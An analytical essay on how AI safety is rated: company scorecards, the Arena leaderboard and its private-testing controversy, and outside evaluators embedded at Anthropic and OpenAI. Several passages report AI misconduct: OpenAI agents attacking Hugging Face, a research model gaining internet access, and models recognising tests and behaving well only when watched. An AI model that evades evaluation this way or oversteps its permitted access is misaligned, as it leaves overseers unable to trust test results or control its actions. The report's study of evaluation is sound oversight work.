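Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure whether 16 companies had acted on eight commitments they signed in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. The researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

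OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13%. The average was 53%. These scores are much higher than SaferAI's because the questions were easier. A company could earn marks on some of them without doing anything. For instance, 14 companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either.

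Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 75.6% of them before discussing their differences. Random guessing would produce agreement on about half, so this is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers disagreed on 117 answers, or about seven per company, and OpenAI finished ahead of Anthropic by a single answer, so the order at the top means very little.

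Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had chosen to disclose, so a "no" could mean that a company had broken its promise or had kept it without disclosing that. The researchers accepted this ambiguity because the promises were public and because relying on disclosure gave every company control over its own score. They also ignored contrary evidence in some cases. For example, Meta received credit for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

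The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in 2023, scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from their training data to how people use their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall is not entirely due to greater secrecy. IBM's high score means that outsiders have more to examine, not that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

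### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind on one scorecard

The scorecards differ most visibly on Meta. The table uses "Google" for both Google and Google DeepMind.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Policies, research, tests and incidents | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices, including research | 20% | 5% |
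| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping 2023 promises | 77% | 67% |

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. Google DeepMind scores far higher than Meta on it. Stelling and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to AI Lab Watch's scope, which covers much more than frameworks.

Meta's framework describes specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and it explains in more detail than Google DeepMind's how the company will monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases that leave the company free to decide later. A rater who reads only the frameworks will therefore put the two companies closer together than one who also counts safety research and reports on individual models.

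Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study is also tiny, at about 21.3% to 20.5% when the four parts are averaged. Meta scored higher on analysing risks and Google DeepMind on reducing them, so a small change in how the parts are weighted would reverse the order.

The scorecards, like sustainability ratings, differ in scope, so neither 5% nor 21% is the "true" figure for Meta. SaferAI's score is better for judging whether Meta has made clear promises, while AI Lab Watch's is better for judging its wider safety work.

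Agreement between these scorecards also calls for some caution, because they share some evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of research papers to assess existential safety. The institute's own reviewers assign the grades, but an error in the shared evidence could still affect several scorecards at once, as happened with the ratings of Enron.

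### Events since July

Two months after the index appeared, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it did so after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Staff at both top-ranked companies also resigned in protest. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and said neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken".

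These events fit some of the reviewers' criticisms. The index had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using new models internally before staff used them widely, and the September incident involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But OpenAI also paused work and later described what had happened, which can count in its favour. Resignations are equally ambiguous, since they may mean that a company ignores its safety staff, or that it employs many people who care about safety and feel able to speak.

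The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two of the nine companies in the index, don't by themselves show that the index is worse than useless. If incidents struck two companies at random, there would be only a 1 in 36 chance that they would be the top two, but the risk is not random. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most powerful models, employ many safety researchers and attract constant press attention. They also disclose more than most of their rivals. A similar incident at DeepSeek or Mistral might never become public.

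Testing the grades against incidents would take decades, even with a complete list of incidents. Suppose that careful companies have a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and careless ones have a 20% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 200 years of company records in each group. Nine companies would take more than 40 years to produce that many records, and their practices would change many times during that period.

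A quicker test would have reviewers make narrower predictions, such as the chance that a company will publish test results by the day it releases its next model. The answers would be clear within months, although they would measure a company's reliability better than the danger of its models.

### First place with a C+

The index does not offer false reassurance, because a C+ is not a good grade by its own standard. But readers may remember only which company came first. Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI but 1.34 points short of an A, and its grade for existential safety is a D+. Although it ranks highest, the reviewers think it has no credible plan for controlling the systems it hopes to build.

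Press coverage has mostly reported both the ranking and the low grades. The full headline of *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, adds that no company earned more than a C+, although the article opens with Anthropic eclipsing its competitors. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the low grades first and told its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs. But the first finding on the institute's own list is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top".

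Developers could clearly use their rank to reassure customers and regulators, but there is little direct evidence yet that either group relies on it. One of the index's reviewers worried about a related problem, "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal. A customer choosing between two developers can reasonably use a relative rank, but a government deciding whether either should be allowed to train a more powerful model needs the absolute grade.

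### Applying the design checklist

| Feature | AI Safety Index | Other scorecards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent choice and payment | Strong: the institute picks the reviewers, who volunteer | Mixed: SaferAI rated a framework it had helped to write |
| 2. Evidence the company does not control | Mixed: mostly company documents, with some outside tests and news | Weak for SaferAI and the White House study, which use only company documents |
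| 3. Fixed, absolute standards | Mixed: a written scale, but no fixed weights | Strong: SaferAI and the White House study publish detailed criteria |
| 4. Changing or unannounced tests | Weak: companies know the indicators | Weak: companies can see the criteria and write to them |
| 5. Scoring against outcomes | Weak: nobody scores the reviewers | Weak |
| 6. Prompt revision without automatic penalties | Mixed: no automatic penalties, but new grades only twice a year | Weak: some scores are more than a year old |
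| 7. Uninvited ratings | Strong: four companies received grades without answering the survey | Strong: all can use public documents |
| 8. Published uncertainty and dissent | Mixed: the institute prints critical comments but hides individual grades | Mixed: the White House study reports how often its scorers disagreed |

AI developers have less influence over these scorecards than over their credit ratings. They cannot switch to a more generous reviewer, and refusing to cooperate does not prevent a bad grade. But the scorecards rest on weaker evidence. Rating agencies can question managers privately, and a listed company's accounts have to pass an audit, while most of the claims in a safety scorecard have had no comparable check.

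Companies can also learn what raises their grades, because the Future of Life Institute advises each one on how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". For some companies, the advice is to publish a whistleblowing policy or a full safety framework, which would be worthwhile regardless of the grade. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies.

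AI developers have a reason to work first on the documents that reviewers read, much as carmakers first strengthened the side of the car that the crash test hit. The index could reduce this problem by checking a few claims in depth each time without announcing which ones. For example, it could ask a company for records of the last three times staff used its whistleblowing channel. If the company refused, reviewers could treat the claim as unsupported instead of assuming it was true.

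## Leaderboards and outside evaluations of AI models

A rater can test AI models directly, much as IIHS crash-tests cars, instead of reading what their developers publish. Public leaderboards rank models by performance. Outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and in 2026 some began working inside the developers' offices.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Hiding the names should stop a famous developer from winning votes on reputation alone.

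Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports teams. It gives each AI model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, ignoring ties:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The method can also compare models that have never been matched directly, as long as a chain of other matchups connects them. But it assumes that each score comes from a fair sample of votes.

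A high Arena score means that visitors liked a model's answers, but the answers may be wrong. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, arguing that visitors reward answers that look impressive. The company sells training data, so it has an interest in criticising free votes, but Arena does not require voters to check the facts.

### Testing in private and publishing the best

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers used data covering 2 million contests and 243 models. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions ahead of its Llama 4 release and Google tested 10. They found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere,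 which competes on the leaderboard.

They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

This resembles rating shopping. A bond issuer asks several agencies to rate one bond, while a developer asks one rater to score several versions of a model. Both can publish the best result and hide the rest. The highest of several imprecise scores will be too high on average, as in the earlier example of three honest raters. Unlike the bond issuer, the developer may also have found a better model, and choosing it is ordinary product development. Only the part of that model's lead that comes from luck misleads readers.

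The identical copies give a rough idea of how large that part is. Their scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of contests, which is a small difference in quality but can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Four times as many votes would halve the error.

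Singh and colleagues give larger estimates for versions that differ in quality, but their figures are inconsistent. One summary in the paper says that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, while the main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique that appears to come from Arena, objects that the researchers' simulation assumed how much the versions' scores would vary. It reports that 50 identical versions had nearly the same scores, but this doesn't settle what happens when the versions differ.

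LMArena also disputed the paper's figures on open models. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put their share at 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of the gap comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models whose files anyone can download (29.7%), for a total of 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues' finding about training is harder to dismiss. Developers can collect the questions that Arena's visitors ask their models, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test similar to Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A developer with more Arena data can therefore rank higher on the leaderboard without making a generally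 better model.

Arena replied that its policy stopped developers from "just reporting the highest score", because it published a score only for the model they released. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a developer could still release whichever version had scored highest.

A developer can also be ranked for a model that differs from the one it releases. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes how Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025 with a version tuned for conversation. When Arena tested the version that users received, it came 32nd. Arena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer and that Arena would update its own policies. Clearer labels would prevent that confusion, but they would not stop a developer from picking the best of many private scores. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every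 score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

### Who pays for the tests

Arena started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and relied on grants and donations, some of them from technology companies. In May 2025, weeks after the dispute, it raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Andreessen Horowitz also owns shares in AI developers. That September Arena began selling private evaluations to developers, so it now ranks some of its own customers, like a bank whose analysts rate its clients. The public casts the votes, which limits how much Arena could help a customer, but its staff still decide which models to test and how often to show them.

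In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published its first paper on FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. In January 2025, Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

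OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and there is no evidence that it broke this agreement. Epoch also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. As with Maverick, the score that had attracted attention, OpenAI's original result, came from a different version than the public one. That version used more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed.

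### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. But such testers have often received a nearly finished model shortly before its public release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests usually come too late. A developer's own staff may use a model long before its release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives the example of OpenAI's AI agents attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It says the problem arose much earlier in development than the usual tests.

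After that attack became public, Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies chose the evaluators themselves and negotiated the terms with them.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports. It can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

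OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators. Their tasks are narrower.

| Evaluator | Developer | Team and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
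| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Continuing collaboration | What happens inside models during training |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

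In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, also acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see a few models and their unedited reasoning, including at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

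That right would have been useful at Enron, where investors did not know what the rating agencies had failed to obtain.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment there but received free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which covers its computing, equipment and desks. Goodfire's role looks more commercial. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares it to contract work because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

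OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce faces a stricter rule and cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but the public would not learn about a danger in an unreleased model. Learning about such dangers is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company.

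Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. For other findings, a delay might leave customers unaware of a problem until after they have started using the model. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish.

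### What METR learned at Anthropic

The first major report shows what inside access can add. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with employees there. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, since a speedup could leave less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour.

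In August Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up that AI had brought to its research at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. Both versions could be accurate, but a reader of the public one would have had little idea how close to double the company thought the speed-up was. A scorecard based on published documents would have missed the difference. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, so outsiders learned of the difference only because the company let METR publish it. A rater that marked Anthropic down for this, but did not penalize companies that share nothing, would encourage developers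 to share less.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

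Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

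METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Mainly because of other evidence, METR still accepted that the risk was very low. It recommended that readers consult its original review, not the version it updated to reflect Anthropic's planned corrections. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently did not end their relationship.

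### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's cars needed special software to detect an emissions test. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often in its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may notice tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, which tested Astra early, concluded that this made its test results much less useful.

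A made-up example shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models if they don't recognise it. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test would then catch only 18% of dangerous models, and a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%. A failure would still be a serious warning.

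Examining what models did during ordinary work, which looks less like a test, is the AI equivalent of measuring Volkswagen's emissions on the road. Apollo's pilot includes this kind of evidence from inside OpenAI, and METR will be able to search records from the training run. Outsiders who can test only a released model would have to rely on whatever its users are willing to share.

### What the law requires

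The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, but it does not generally require outsiders to do this. A code of practice from July 2025 asks developers to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

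California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators and, when they release a new model, to what extent those evaluators took part. It does not require developers to hire any. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code gives a particular evaluator a permanent place inside a company, so the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI provide more access than either requires, but are easier to end.

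### Applying the design checklist

| Feature | Arena | Evaluators inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent choice and payment | Mixed: the public votes, but developers buy Arena's private evaluations | Mixed: METR and Transluce take no fee, but the developer chooses them |
| 2. Evidence the company does not control | Mixed: developers cannot control the votes, but some can choose which version to publish | Mixed: evaluators run their own tests but depend on the company for records |
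| 3. Fixed, absolute standards | Weak: scores only compare models | Mixed: METR checked Anthropic against a threshold that Anthropic had set |
| 4. Changing or unannounced tests | Strong: visitors keep asking new questions | Mixed: METR can choose what to look for in OpenAI's training run, but OpenAI chose the run |
| 5. Scoring against outcomes | Weak: nobody checks votes against later results | Weak: the arrangements are too new |
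| 6. Prompt revision without automatic penalties | Strong: scores change as votes arrive | Mixed: no automatic penalties, but reports are occasional and companies may ask for delays |
| 7. Uninvited ratings and no veto | Mixed: Arena can test public models, but developers can withhold private scores | Weak to mixed: the company must invite the evaluator and can redact its report |
| 8. Published uncertainty and dissent | Mixed: Arena publishes margins of error but not every score | Strong for METR, which published a range and described what was missing |

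The third feature makes Arena especially vulnerable to a hype cycle, because some model always ranks first. Its questions change constantly, which makes memorising the answers harder, but a developer can still learn what voters like.

### Access and dependence

Inside evaluators can see training records and talk to staff, but only while the company cooperates. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this dependence makes METR too weak to restrain Anthropic. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to give up the audit.

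METR's refusal of payment does not remove this problem. In the experiment by Keser and colleagues, raters gave false good ratings to keep a client, even though their fee did not depend on the verdict. An unpaid evaluator can also want a company to invite it back, because it needs access to do its work. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of their models. Having several companies to work with gives METR some protection if one withdraws, but a reputation for being difficult could lead several to withdraw at once.

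Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and their regulator can order a bank to change. Even with these powers, supervision can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, found in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they had identified.

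Refusing to cooperate with developers would not solve the problem either, because an uninvited tester could not have read Anthropic's private risk report or searched OpenAI's training records. METR's published criticism is good evidence that an invited evaluator can stay frank, at least for now. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a report threatened a major release or a company's share price, because none of the criticism so far seems to have harmed a developer that much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that inside evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

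Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment early in 2027. The fear of dependence will look less serious if OpenAI expands Transluce's access even after an unfavourable first report. If OpenAI instead reduces or ends that access, other evaluators will know that an unfavourable report can lead to such restrictions.
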